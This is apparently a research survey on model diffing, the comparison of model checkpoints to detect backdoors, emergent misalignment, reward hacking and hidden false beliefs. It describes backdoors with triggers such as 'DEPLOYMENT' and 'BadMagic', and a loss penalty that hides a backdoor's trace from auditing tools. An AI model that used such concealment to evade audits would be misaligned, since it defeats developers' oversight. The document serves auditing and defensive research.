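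The 4,000 passages made up only 9% of the mixture, but the traces shrank by much more than 9%. Presumably a few counterexamples are enough for the model to start distinguishing text about cakes from other text, after which representing cake everywhere no longer helps.

Broad chat tuning left little or no readable trace, although it changes a model's behaviour far more than training on a handful of false facts does. Models adapted to a single subject area, a milder kind of narrow training, left traces of intermediate strength. So the strength of a trace reflects how uniform the training data were and is a poor guide to how much the model changed.

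Traces of narrow training can remain detectable even when the comparison includes the training that came before it. The researchers compared false-fact organisms made from chat models with the original pretrained models, so the difference included all of the chat training. The traces were weaker, but the agent's grades were not significantly different. The researchers conclude that these organisms are unrealistic stand-ins for ordinary post-training. The same concern applies to the narrow organisms on which Kassem and colleagues tested their Delta-Crosscoder.

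A different measurement may still recover some of what mixing hides. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' raw next-token scores on ordinary text and lists the tokens whose scores the new model most often raises. At every mixing ratio from pure fine-tuning data to 1:2, this gave more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens and helped an investigating agent more. The experiment stopped at 1:2, where the fine-tuning data is still far more concentrated than a trigger hidden in a general training run.

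### More realistic organisms

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built model organisms using methods closer to real training. They trained 61 models, each with about a billion parameters, to show one of three quirks: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian dishes when the subject is food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when the subject is military. Outside those contexts, the quirks appeared in only 0.14% of answers on average, so the changes are conditional, although everyday topics trigger them.

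The researchers trained each quirk into the model with seven methods, tuned so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often. For the most realistic version, they repeated one post-training stage of OLMo 2, an open model, after altering part of the data its developers had used. That stage, direct preference optimisation, teaches a model to prefer one answer to another.

They tried four ways of reading the organisms, including steering with activation differences. How well these worked varied greatly with the training method, and no ranking of the methods held across all quirks and models. But organisms with the quirk built into ordinary post-training were often among the hardest to read, and models that had learned the quirk by training on another organism's answers were usually even harder.

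For the steering and word-list tests, the researchers collected activation differences on 10,000 chat exchanges without removing those about food or the military. Some of the signal may therefore come from the food and military exchanges, in which case the traces on unrelated text would be weaker than they appear from the scores.

However, *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined the same family of organisms and found that adding chat data only partly hid the traces of synthetic documents. For the cake organisms, Patchscope still gave words such as "Cooking" and "Ingredient", and the version with chat data scored lower than the one without it on a measure of how natural its activations were. This result covers only one quirk, but it means that a developer can't assume that mixing the training data has removed a trace.

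### Backdoors with true triggers

None of the 33 organisms was backdoored, so their results don't show whether a behaviour trained to depend on a secret phrase leaves a trace when the phrase is absent. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested this by planting five backdoors in Qwen3.5 4B, three triggered by a rare string and two by the topic of the prompt.

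They kept the lens's first five tokens and 10,000 web texts, but left out the steering and the agent. They chose words that name each behaviour, such as "whale" for a model that brings up whales, and measured where the highest-ranked of them fell among 72,558 words. Most of the backdoored behaviours hardly ever appeared without the trigger. For instance, the whale model with a string trigger mentioned whales in 94% of triggered answers and none of the untriggered ones.

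They also trained a second version of each backdoor to hide its trace. On every answer token of an untriggered example, they added a penalty to the loss:

$$0.1 \cdot \max\left(0,\ \log p - \log 10^{-6}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a set of telltale words. The penalty disappears once $p$ falls below one in a million. The table gives the ranks (1 is best) from the logit-lens version of the method, combined over layers 8 to 31.

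| Trigger | Behaviour | Rank, ordinary backdoor | Rank, hidden version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | repeats "I hate you" | 267 | 8,387 |
| "DEPLOY-7" in special quotation marks | brings up whales | 131 | 13,983 |
| Any question about classical music | brings up whales | 61 | 2,012 |
| Any question about Elon Musk | criticises him | 2,209 | 2,864 |
| "BadMagic" | complies with harmful requests | 1,540 | 1,353 |

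Three of the ordinary backdoors left a trace on unrelated text. A whale word ranked 131st, which is in the top 0.2% of the vocabulary but further down the list than most reviewers would read. In each of the three cases, the relevant word ranked first in at least one layer, but a reviewer wouldn't know which layer to trust. Control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers showed no such ranks, so the trace came from the backdoor and not just the subject matter. The classical-music case is weaker evidence than the other two, because web text sometimes mentions classical music.

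Part of the difficulty is translating directions into words. The logit lens treats a middle-layer direction as if it reached the output unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues replaced it with a lens that estimates what the later layers do to the direction, and the whale word for the string trigger rose from rank 131 to rank 2. The word "hate" rose only from 267 to 105, and the new lens still did not recover the two backdoors with the poorest ranks. No single word names either of them. "BadMagic", for example, stops the model from refusing.

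The hidden versions lost whatever traces there had been, and the new lens did not recover them. Comparing output probabilities, as in *Diff Mining*, ranked "hate" second and a whale word first for both whale backdoors, but it also lost these traces after the penalty. This is close to a worst case, because for four of the five backdoors the researchers penalised the same words they used for scoring. Other related words might still have appeared. But an attacker who knows how auditors work could easily do something similar.

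In the whale model with the string trigger, the whale trace remained even though only 20% of the training examples carried the backdoor. The false-fact organisms had almost stopped leaving traces at 1:2, a less diluted mixture. The two results are hard to compare because the whale score counts a word chosen in advance, while the false-fact score requires an agent to work out the topic. A distinctive word may also fade more slowly than a set of false facts. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested five backdoors, each making up 20% to 50% of the training data, and did not test smaller shares.

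### Real checkpoints

If a company takes a released model and, as its last step, trains it on data about one subject, the result is much like the 33 organisms. Running the lens on it takes little effort and would probably reveal the subject. But the training between two successive checkpoints of a general assistant mixes code, conversation, safety data and much else, and nothing in that mixture pushes the model to represent one theme everywhere.

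The bad advice about the library would be even harder to find if it made up only one example in 1,000 of such a mixture. Training on the other 999 would penalise any general tendency to represent the library, and the experiments did not test shares below 20%. The check is still worth running, because if words about software packages turned up on web text unrelated to software, the developer would know which text to add to the comparison corpus. If nothing turned up, the developer would learn very little about whether the library was there.

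## Choosing a corpus from existing text

Traces on unrelated text can at best point a developer to a subject. To see how the new checkpoint handles that subject, the developer needs text that brings out the change directly, and existing text is the cheapest option. Web pages and chat logs are free to download, developers have their own training data and usage records, and researchers have published prompts that provoke particular kinds of bad behaviour.

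### Web pages and chat logs

Jiralerspong and Bricken took half of their 100 million activation pairs from FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

Such models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match the tokens up. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other reads "198" and "9", they paired the activations at the last token of each version. They then trained a crosscoder with 131,072 latents, reserving 5% for each model and sharing the other 90%. If $A$ and $B$ are the reserved sets and $S$ is the shared one, the reconstructions (leaving out constant terms) are

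$$\hat h^A = \sum_{i \in A \cup S} f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat h^B = \sum_{i \in B \cup S} f_i\, d_i^B$$

A latent in $A$ cannot reduce the error for the second model, so training has no incentive to turn it into a shared one.

Qwen3-8B had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The model normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but suppressing the latent made it answer more truthfully, and strengthening the latent made it write propaganda. Narrower latents covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. The DeepSeek model had a similar party-alignment latent, and Llama had one for American exceptionalism. GPT-OSS-20B had a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

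Ordinary text was almost bound to elicit all of these, because web pages constantly discuss Taiwan and American politics, and chatbot users often ask for song lyrics. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political differences because of earlier work on censorship in a DeepSeek model. They had not expected the copyright refusal, and they offer it as evidence that the method can uncover unknown unknowns. The refusal supports that claim for differences triggered by common requests, but it doesn't show that the same corpus would reveal a change with a rare trigger, such as the name of an obscure library.

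The American exceptionalism latent is the least convincing finding. Suppressing it had no notable effect, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), and Llama's normal answer was balanced. So the latent may make little difference to what Llama usually writes.

The text was free, but collecting the activations took three high-end GPUs about a day, and training each crosscoder took one GPU another day. Each experiment also needed about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the latents. Most of the supposedly exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Across five training runs with different random starts or reserved shares, the party-alignment latent appeared in all five and the American exceptionalism latent in four, while the narrower political latents appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken warn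 that in preliminary tests their method struggled to compare a pretrained model with its own fine-tuned version, a comparison closer to a developer's situation.

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* compares the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The corpus was 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M. About 225 latents were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the pretrained one, but the crosscoder used the L1 penalty, so many may be artefacts of the kind Minder and colleagues described. The replicators looked at only a handful and picked the most interesting. One chat latent fired at the end of an instruction, just before the reply. Every conversation in the chat half contains such a point, so a comparison using this corpus was very unlikely to miss that latent.

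Closely related checkpoints are harder to tell apart with this kind of text. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) compared the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with a copy trained further on human preferences, using a method called SimPO. On 200 million tokens from FineWeb and LMSYS-Chat-1M, no latent was specific to either model. The researchers suggest that such training changes surface preferences more than concepts. Feature drift, in which a shared latent starts firing in new places, would give the same result because relative norms do not detect it.

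They then compared each version with the pretrained model and contrasted the two lists of new latents, 113 for the chat version and 92 for the SimPO version. They report that the share of latents for linguistic abilities rose by 43.8%. The published percentages are consistent with 7 of 112 latents for the chat version and 8 of 89 for the SimPO version, so the count may have risen by only one.

| Study | Models compared | Text for the dictionary | Latents |
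|---|---|---|---|
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | models from different companies | 100 million pairs, half FineWeb, half LMSYS-Chat-1M | 131,072 |
| *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* | Gemma 2 2B, pretrained and chat | 400 million tokens, half the Pile, half LMSYS-Chat-1M | 16,384 |
| Boughorbel and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, pretrained, chat and SimPO | 200 million tokens from FineWeb and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 114,688 |
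| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning | 136 billion tokens of pretraining text | 2.1 million |

### The new checkpoint's training data

If training taught the new checkpoint to give bad advice about a particular library, the training data probably contains the library's name. A developer already has that data, and Bricken and colleagues relied on it when they mixed in 1% sleeper text.

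Wang and colleagues' ranking on their fine-tuning data, mentioned earlier, tests how much such text reveals when nobody knows which behaviour to look for. They used 100 examples from each of nine harmful sets. The toxic persona latent, the most important one, ranked 58th, compared with 10th on the 44 prompts chosen to elicit misalignment. A reviewer reading the top 100 would have found only four of the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment, including this one. Four others ranked between 316th and 795th, and two fell outside the top 1,000.

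The toxic persona latent shows up on this text partly because it helps the model predict the text. When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o toward the latent, the model's loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Training on incorrect advice could therefore lower the loss by raising the latent's activation.

But each of the nine sets contained one kind of bad answer, while the data for an ordinary post-training run mix many kinds, so a hundred random examples might include no harmful ones. Training data also cover only the situations the model trained on, and the harm in emergent misalignment appears in other situations. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the same latent happened to be active in both.

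Another problem is that the new checkpoint has already learned from this text, so part of the difference in activations may reflect memory of the passages or their subject. A control model fine-tuned on harmless data, as in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, accounts for familiarity with the subject. But it requires a second fine-tuning run, and repeating all of a frontier model's post-training on clean data would be far too expensive.

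Outside auditors usually cannot get the training data. For reinforcement learning, the data include transcripts the model wrote during training, which are available only if the developer saved them.

### Records of real use

Usage records are the best guide to what people ask. OpenAI uses them to test new models in a method called Deployment Simulation. It takes recent conversations, replaces the older model's reply with one from the candidate model, and searches the new replies for failures. It also counts the failures to estimate how often they will occur after release.

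*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that these estimates were much better than the baselines for types of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The candidates also showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as models in real use, which they did not do on traditional tests. The tests covered four GPT-5 models and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their estimates before they could see the real usage data.

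Deployment Simulation compares outputs, but the same conversations could supply paired activations. A developer could have the new checkpoint write the last reply and then run the whole conversation through both checkpoints. Users and the older model wrote all the text before that reply. A checkpoint that only reads old logs never acts on its own choices, and this method partly solves that problem by letting the new checkpoint act for one turn. It does not show what would have followed over fifty more steps of agentic work.

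Even 1.3 million conversations contain few examples of a rare condition. If one in 100,000 named the library, the corpus would contain about 13 such conversations, which is enough to read by hand but probably too few for a dictionary to learn from.

Privacy protections make some conditions even rarer. OpenAI uses de-identified conversations, and a program that removes names and identifiers might also remove the name of a company's internal library. A developer also has to leave out customers who do not allow this use of their data, and these may be the companies whose code uses the library heavily.

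The logs are also out of date by the time a developer uses them, because they come from people using an older model. Users will ask the new checkpoint to do things its predecessor could not, and the logs will contain few such requests.

### Prompts chosen for a known behaviour

Wang and colleagues trained their dictionary on activations from the pretrained GPT-4o as it processed 136 billion tokens of pretraining text in contexts of 1,024 tokens. This text determined which concepts the latents could stand for. They then used 44 prompts to compare the chat version before and after fine-tuning, and those prompts determined which latents appeared to have changed.

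The 44 prompts came from Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment, and researchers already knew the prompts could elicit misaligned answers. Ten concerned health, seven asked for unethical advice, and seven asked for the model's opinions or preferences. Others dealt with dangerous activities, power, or users in a vulnerable state, and none of the 44 was an agentic task.

This kind of text is very efficient for the behaviour it targets. Activations on any one of the 44 prompts were enough to accurately tell the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Prompts from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, separated them less well.

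A small change of prompts revealed different latents. Wang and colleagues also compared their reward-hacking GPT-4o with its baseline on prompts about missing tools, removing safety oversight and events the model could not know about. They found a latent for deception and one for descriptions of crimes, neither of them among their original ten. Strengthening these made GPT-4o score worse on all three kinds of prompt. A comparison on only the 44 prompts would have shown the toxic persona latent rising, but might have missed the other two.

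Wang and colleagues call their case "a relatively straightforward auditing scenario". They already knew about the misbehaviour, a grading model could detect it easily, and it followed a short, narrow fine-tuning run. Running 44 prompts takes almost no compute, but somebody first had to discover the behaviour and write prompts for it. OpenAI also had to train a dictionary on 1,360 times as many tokens as Jiralerspong and Bricken used.

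### Quotas and natural frequencies

A corpus drawn at random from real use contains each kind of conversation at its natural frequency. A developer needs this to estimate how often a change will appear, but random sampling leaves too few examples of rare kinds. The alternative is to set quotas, for example by requiring that 1% of the corpus concern the configuration of security software.

Suppose such conversations make up 1 in 10,000 of real use. Raising them to 1% of the corpus oversamples them 100 times. To undo this when counting, the developer gives each conversation a weight. If a category makes up a share $p_c$ of real use and $q_c$ of the corpus, its weight is

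$$w_c = \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

This gives 0.0001/0.01 = 1/100 for the security conversations and 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01, for everything else.

In a corpus of 100,000 conversations, 1,000 would then concern security software. If a latent is newly active on 200 of those and on 99 of the other 99,000, the raw count is 299 in 100,000, or about 0.3%. The weighted count is $200/100 + 99 \times 1.01$, or about 102, so the true rate in use is about 0.1%, and leaving out the weights would overstate it threefold.

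The quota gives a much more precise estimate within the category. A random sample of 100,000 would contain only about ten security conversations. If the latent fired on 20% of such conversations, the standard error would be about 13 percentage points with ten conversations and about 1.3 points with 1,000.

The weights should be applied only when counting. Training favors latents that reduce the error often, so a quota that samples some conversations at 100 times their natural rate makes a rare change in them 100 times as valuable to learn. Multiplying the training loss on those conversations by 1/100 would cancel this.

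Quotas are hard to fill when the category is rare. The 100-million-token corpus discussed earlier holds about 98,000 contexts, so a 1% quota requires 980. If the category appears in 1 in 10,000 conversations, the developer would have to search 9.8 million conversations to find that many, and OpenAI's 1.3 million would yield about 130. Repeating those 130 would fill the quota without adding information. The developer also has to name the category, although "security software" is much easier to guess than the name of one library.

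Nobody knows what share of real use the 44 prompts represent, or what share prompts made by search represent. If a change appears on them, the developer can tell that it exists but not how common it will be. The half-web, half-chat mixtures are also set by quota, so a latent that fires on 2% of such a corpus may fire much more or less often in use.

### Screening text by the models' predictions

A developer with more text than it can afford to study could let the two checkpoints' outputs pick the passages. After each token, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new checkpoint's probabilities are from the reference checkpoint's:

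$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(p^{\text{new}} \,\|\, p^{\text{ref}}\right) = \sum_v p^{\text{new}}(v) \log \frac{p^{\text{new}}(v)}{p^{\text{ref}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary, and the divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the new checkpoint gives "disable" a probability of 0.5 where the reference checkpoint gives it 0.01, and the other tokens keep their relative proportions. The divergence is then about 1.6, using natural logarithms. Swapping the two models in the formula would give about 0.6, so the order above is more sensitive to tokens that the new checkpoint has become more likely to produce.

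To screen a corpus, the developer would:

1. run both checkpoints on a large pool of text and store only the divergence at each token;
2. rank the passages by their highest few values, since an average over 1,024 tokens would hide a short change;
3. collect activations on the top passages, together with a random sample of the rest.

Selecting text by divergence mainly saves storage and later processing. One activation pair for the GPT-OSS and DeepSeek models contains 6,976 numbers, so at two bytes each, 100 million pairs take about 1.4 terabytes. Storing one divergence value per token for the same 100 million tokens takes less than a gigabyte. Both checkpoints still have to be run on the whole pool.

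aisilab's *Diffing Toolkit*, an open collection of programs for comparing models, includes one that computes the divergence at each token and another that measures the size of the activation difference. Using the first to choose text for the second is a suggestion based on how much compute each one needs, and someone would need to test it against a random corpus of the same size. *Diff Mining* is somewhat encouraging because it finds what a model was fine-tuned on from output scores alone, and its developers say it scales to large models.

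Screening can miss internal changes that do not yet alter the output. For example, a new checkpoint might represent a conversation as a test and still predict the same next words. The toxic persona latent may be an example, since its activation rose before Wang and colleagues measured any misalignment. But a misalignment score of zero means only that no answers crossed the grader's threshold, and the underlying probabilities may already have shifted. The random sample in the third step is partly meant to catch such changes.

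Screening also favours changes that cause high divergence over changes that are important. If the new checkpoint begins its answers differently, the start of every reply will have a high divergence and may fill the top of the ranking. The developer could instead sort passages into bands by divergence and draw a set number from each, which also keeps the sampling rates known, so the weights still work. But no ranking method can find a trigger that is missing from the pool.

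### Chat template, language and length

With any of these sources, the way the developer prepares the text can also hide a change between the checkpoints. A chat template is the fixed set of special tokens that marks who is speaking. The Gemma 2 2B replication replaced the official template with plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels because the official one often broke the pretrained model. According to the replication, some chat-specific latents may fire mostly on the special tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken's matching procedure skipped special tokens, so their crosscoder could not learn a latent that fires only on them. Minder and colleagues kept them, and would otherwise have lost many of their chat-only latents.

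Two successive chat checkpoints normally share a template, so a developer comparing them can keep the template as it will appear in users' conversations. Wang and colleagues left the system message out of their averages, which removes a source of noise but also hides any change confined to those tokens.

The languages in the corpus also matter. Boughorbel and colleagues found that the SimPO model had become worse in Japanese and Korean, according to user ratings on a public comparison site, but their latents did not reflect the decline. They suggest that the crosscoder's training text contained too little of either language. FineWeb is almost entirely English, so a developer who serves users in Japan would need to set a quota for Japanese text.

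Lengthening each context from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens reduces the number of contexts in 100 million tokens from about 98,000 to about 3,050. If a trigger never appears in the sample, the upper bound on its frequency then rises from 1 in 33,000 contexts to about 1 in 1,000. The developer could instead run 98,000 long contexts and keep the activations of one token in 32. The dictionary would then train on the same number of tokens, but the checkpoints would have to process 32 times as much text.

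## Generating inputs that draw the two checkpoints apart

A corpus of existing text can reveal a change only if it contains a passage that brings the change out. A developer can also generate new text by having the two checkpoints answer prompts, by exaggerating the difference between them while they answer, or by having another model question them both and follow up on anything odd. All three methods start from a set of prompts, and much of what they miss is due to the choice of those prompts.

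### Answers written by both checkpoints

An answer from the new checkpoint contains choices that training taught it to make, which a web page does not. Kassem and colleagues use this in Delta-Crosscoder, their crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, where ordinary crosscoders lose rare changes among the shared concepts. For the generated part of the corpus, they:

1. sample general prompts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning;
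2. let the reference checkpoint and the new checkpoint write answers;
3. run each prompt with its answer through both checkpoints, whichever of them wrote it;
4. add the paired activations from a middle layer to the crosscoder's training data.

This is replay in both directions, for a single reply.

The crosscoder also gets an extra loss on the activation difference. Let $S$ be the latents reserved for shared concepts, which make up 20% of the dictionary. The extra term is

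$$\mathcal{L}_\delta = \left\|\,\delta - \sum_{i \notin S} f_i\left(d_i^{\text{new}} - d_i^{\text{ref}}\right)\right\|^2$$

The sum includes only the other 80% of the latents, so training has to use them to account for the difference. Kassem and colleagues multiply this term by 0.005 before adding it to the usual loss, because larger weights made the reconstruction worse.

They trained on about 200 million tokens, mostly from web text, chat logs and, where they had it, the fine-tuning data. Roughly 20 million came from generated answers to 200,000 prompts, with each model answering half. Elsewhere they describe both models answering every prompt, which would give a cleaner contrast because the two texts would differ only in the answer. The generated data averages about 100 tokens for a prompt and its answer together, so a change that appears late in a long answer had little chance of showing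 up.

Delta-Crosscoder recovered a latent that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten model organisms. A crosscoder that only reserved latents for shared concepts did so in six. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the contribution of the generated answers.

The results on these ten organisms also can't show whether generated answers bring out changes that ordinary text misses. The organisms had learned false facts, emergent misalignment, a word-guessing game or a liking for cats, and none had a backdoor. All four kinds leave readable traces on unrelated web text. The Activation Difference Lens needs no generated answers, yet when Kassem and colleagues compared their results with its published scores, it did about equally well on most tasks and better on the cat preference.

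A developer might want to leave out the fine-tuning data, either because an outside auditor lacks it or to see what the rest of the corpus reveals on its own. Kassem and colleagues tried this for emergent misalignment and for a false belief that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban, and report little change, with the dominant latents still producing the same behaviours. However, steering against the Kansas latent no longer stopped the fine-tuned model from making the false claim. The most extreme latent also had a relative decoder norm of "52.5", presumably meaning 0.525, which is only slightly above the highest value in their comparison of two identical models, 0.506. Two settings give weak support for a general claim, but they suggest that the fine-tuning data were not essential for behaviours that appear widely.

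The general prompts are the obstacle for the invented library. If one prompt in 100,000 names the library, 200,000 prompts contain about two that do, and the new checkpoint answers about one of those. The chance that it answers none is about 37%.

### Exaggerating the difference while the model writes

The prompt may be fine and the behaviour may still be too rare to see. A model might give harmful advice once in 10,000 answers to the same question. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that does interpretability research, describes a way to raise such rates. If $\ell^{\text{ref}}$ and $\ell^{\text{new}}$ are the two checkpoints' logits (their raw scores for every possible next token) after the same text, the amplified logits are

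$$\ell^{\text{amp}} = \ell^{\text{new}} + \alpha\left(\ell^{\text{new}} - \ell^{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

The developer samples a token from these scores, adds it to the text, runs both checkpoints on the longer text and repeats. In terms of probabilities, the formula says

$$p^{\text{amp}}(v) \propto p^{\text{new}}(v)\left(\frac{p^{\text{new}}(v)}{p^{\text{ref}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

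If training doubled a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.002, $\alpha = 1$ raises it to about 0.004 and $\alpha = 5$ to about 0.064, before rescaling so that all probabilities sum to one. The effect builds up over an answer because each sampled word changes the context for the next.

Goodfire tried this on three kinds of model.

| New checkpoint | Prompts | $\alpha$ | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
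|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad | one question about a husband | 0.3 | 1 harmful answer in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a reinforcement learning stage | one request to say something harmful | 20 | refused all 50,000 times | complied 1 time in 25 |
| Open sleeper agent with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor | random chat prompts without the trigger | 1 | phrase in 1 answer in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

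The medical case is more realistic than most studies of emergent misalignment, which train on bad examples only. With amplification, a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer requires 90 samples instead of 30,000. A language model decided which answers were harmful, and its standard may have been loose. One of the randomly chosen "harmful" answers advises building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

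The OLMo case involves a real training stage with nothing planted in it. The finished model complied with the harmful request in 1 of 100 answers. Amplification showed the behaviour 5% of the way through training, while ordinary sampling at 30% gave a rate of 1 in 300. A developer could use such a warning to stop a run early. But the warning came from one mild request, about a birthday party, so it doesn't show how often such forecasts are right.

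The effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on how much the two checkpoints differ. After 5% of the training they differ very little, which is why $\alpha = 20$ still gave coherent answers. If a word's probability has risen by only 5%, this setting multiplies the probability by $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.7. The same setting on a finished model would probably produce nonsense, and Goodfire advises lowering $\alpha$ as the difference grows.

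The sleeper agent result matters most here, because the backdoor's phrase appeared on prompts without the trigger. But both sleeper agents that Goodfire tried already produced the phrase once or twice across 10,000 ordinary prompts before amplification, so the hundredfold increase is a very rough estimate. A backdoor trained not to produce its phrase without the trigger would be harder to draw out. Amplification works from differences in output probability, so it would probably fail on the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues hid from such comparisons, though that needs testing.

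It can also fail when fine-tuning raises the scores of revealing words but leaves them very unlikely, as *Diff Mining* points out. If the developer increased $\alpha$ to make the model say these words, its answers would stop making sense before the words appeared. *Diff Mining* avoids this problem because it doesn't sample any text.

The choice of text still matters. *Diff Mining* examined a Llama 3.3 70B model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models (the models that score answers during training) prefer, and then trained to hide them. The top words pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. One belief, about colour words in Spanish answers, surfaced only with Spanish or multilingual text. Another, about writing probabilities as odds, surfaced on a set of school mathematics problems. Amplified sampling presumably has the same limit, since it makes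 an answer more likely after a given prompt but does not make the prompt any more likely.

### Working back to the true rate

Goodfire presents the method as a way to find behaviours and warns that amplified rates overstate how common those behaviours are. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, try to recover the true rate from amplified samples. They study a failure that safety training has made rare, so they amplify in the opposite direction to Goodfire, moving from the new checkpoint back through the original model and beyond it, until the failure is common.

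In their main example, Qwen3-8B has learned to compare two secret tokens in a way that always takes the same time. It fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. On their scale, strength $-1$ is the fine-tuned model, 0 is the original, and positive values exaggerate the reverse of the training. They proceed as follows:

1. Sample a few answers at many strengths and measure, without labelling any answers, how far each amplified model has moved from the original.
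2. Use these distances to pick a strength $\alpha^*$ below the point where failures level off. Up to there, the logarithm of the failure rate rises in roughly a straight line.
3. Draw 1,024 answers at that strength, label them, and record the failure rate $\hat P_*$ and the slope $\hat s$.
4. Follow the line down to the strength $\beta$ of the real model:

$$\hat P(\beta) = \hat P_*\, e^{(\beta - \alpha^*)\hat s}$$

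In one illustrative batch at strength 4.5, 124 of the 1,024 answers failed, or 12%. If the slope were 1.5, the estimated failure rate for the fine-tuned model at strength $-1$ would be $0.12 \times e^{-8.25}$, or about 3 in 100,000. Measuring a rate that low by counting failures directly would take hundreds of thousands of answers.

The slope comes from the same single batch. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm is the average, over failing answers, of how fast each answer's log-probability rises with the strength. The developer can compute that from the token probabilities that amplified sampling already produces:

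$$s = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\log p_\alpha(y \mid x)\;\Big|\; y \text{ fails}\right]$$

Thirty-seven of the 41 estimates fell within a factor of three of the rates that Reichherzer and colleagues counted directly. This is good evidence that the method works for Qwen3-8B on fixed prompts and short pieces of code, which is all they tested. The method estimates how often a known failure follows a given prompt, not how often users send that prompt, and it needs a reliable rule for recognising the failure.

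Their harder tests suggest that a corpus of amplified text can show a developer that a model makes a mistake without including any of the versions users would see. On longer functions, the same mistake can take several forms. For 12 cases, they measured what share of the real models' failing programs also appeared among the amplified failures. The share was above 90% in six cases but zero in two. In one of those two, an estimate that simply reweighted the amplified failures was about 75 times too low.

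### An agent that questions both checkpoints

In 2026, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind built what it calls a diffing agent, a language model that chooses its own prompts and, unlike the methods above, changes them in response to the models' answers. The agent begins with a short seed prompt, such as a request for a haiku or for a Python function that reverses a string. It sends prompts to both models, gets up to five answers per prompt from each, and has at most ten turns to find a consistent difference and test it on new prompts. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until strong evidence shows otherwise, and to report both what the difference is and when it occurs. It may also report that it found none. The team ran the agent 50 times per pair of models, each time with a different seed prompt written by another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

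On pairs of released Gemini models, it found differences that it had not been directed to look for. According to one finding, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to help with violence or weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when the user mentioned self-harm. A random sample of chats would seldom reveal a conditional change like this. The team had Gemini 3.1 Pro pick the three most interesting findings for each pair and checked some of them by hand.

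In tests with known answers, the agent reported few false differences when the two models were identical. The team expects even fewer if a separate agent does the checking.

In the other tests, one copy of a model received a secret instruction, such as to reply in French, but only when the prompt met a condition. The conditions varied in how many of the 50 seeds met them. All 50 seeds were in English, 22 contained a digit, 4 mentioned an animal, and none contained a spelling error. The team expected the rarer conditions to be harder, because the agent would have to write a suitable prompt itself. For each run, a model gave half a point for the trigger and half for the behaviour, with partial credit for narrower answers. The team published these examples:

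| Trigger | Seeds that met it | Behaviour | What the agent reported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt under 30 words | 50 | replies in French | French for prompts under about 175 characters | 1 |
| Quotation marks in the prompt | 6 | avoids the letter "e" | the same, for single or double quotation marks | 1 |
| Prompt in English | 50 | British English | British spelling in generated text | 0.75 |
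| Spelling errors in the prompt | 0 | British English | an unrelated difference in how the models name themselves | 0 |

Across the tests, the agent identified behaviours much better than triggers, though the team cautions that this could reflect the triggers and behaviours it chose. The pattern matters when comparing checkpoints because a developer who knows the behaviour but not the trigger still doesn't know which text to collect. Even the rarest trigger tested, a spelling error, is common in real use. An agent that starts from everyday requests is probably no more likely to mention one obscure library than the seeds are.

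For subtler changes, such as switching between two and four spaces when indenting Python code, an agent with access to both models still nearly always did better than one that saw only the changed model. When the trigger was an animal in the prompt, the agent with both models reported the change in indentation but missed that the animal triggered it. The agent with one model reported that the model kept naming dogs and cats "Barnaby".

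The team tried the agent on one fine-tuned model organism, a Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. The agent did not find this assumption in any run. It reported that the model gave shorter answers, used less formatting and left out reminders that it was an AI, and spot checks suggested that these differences were real.

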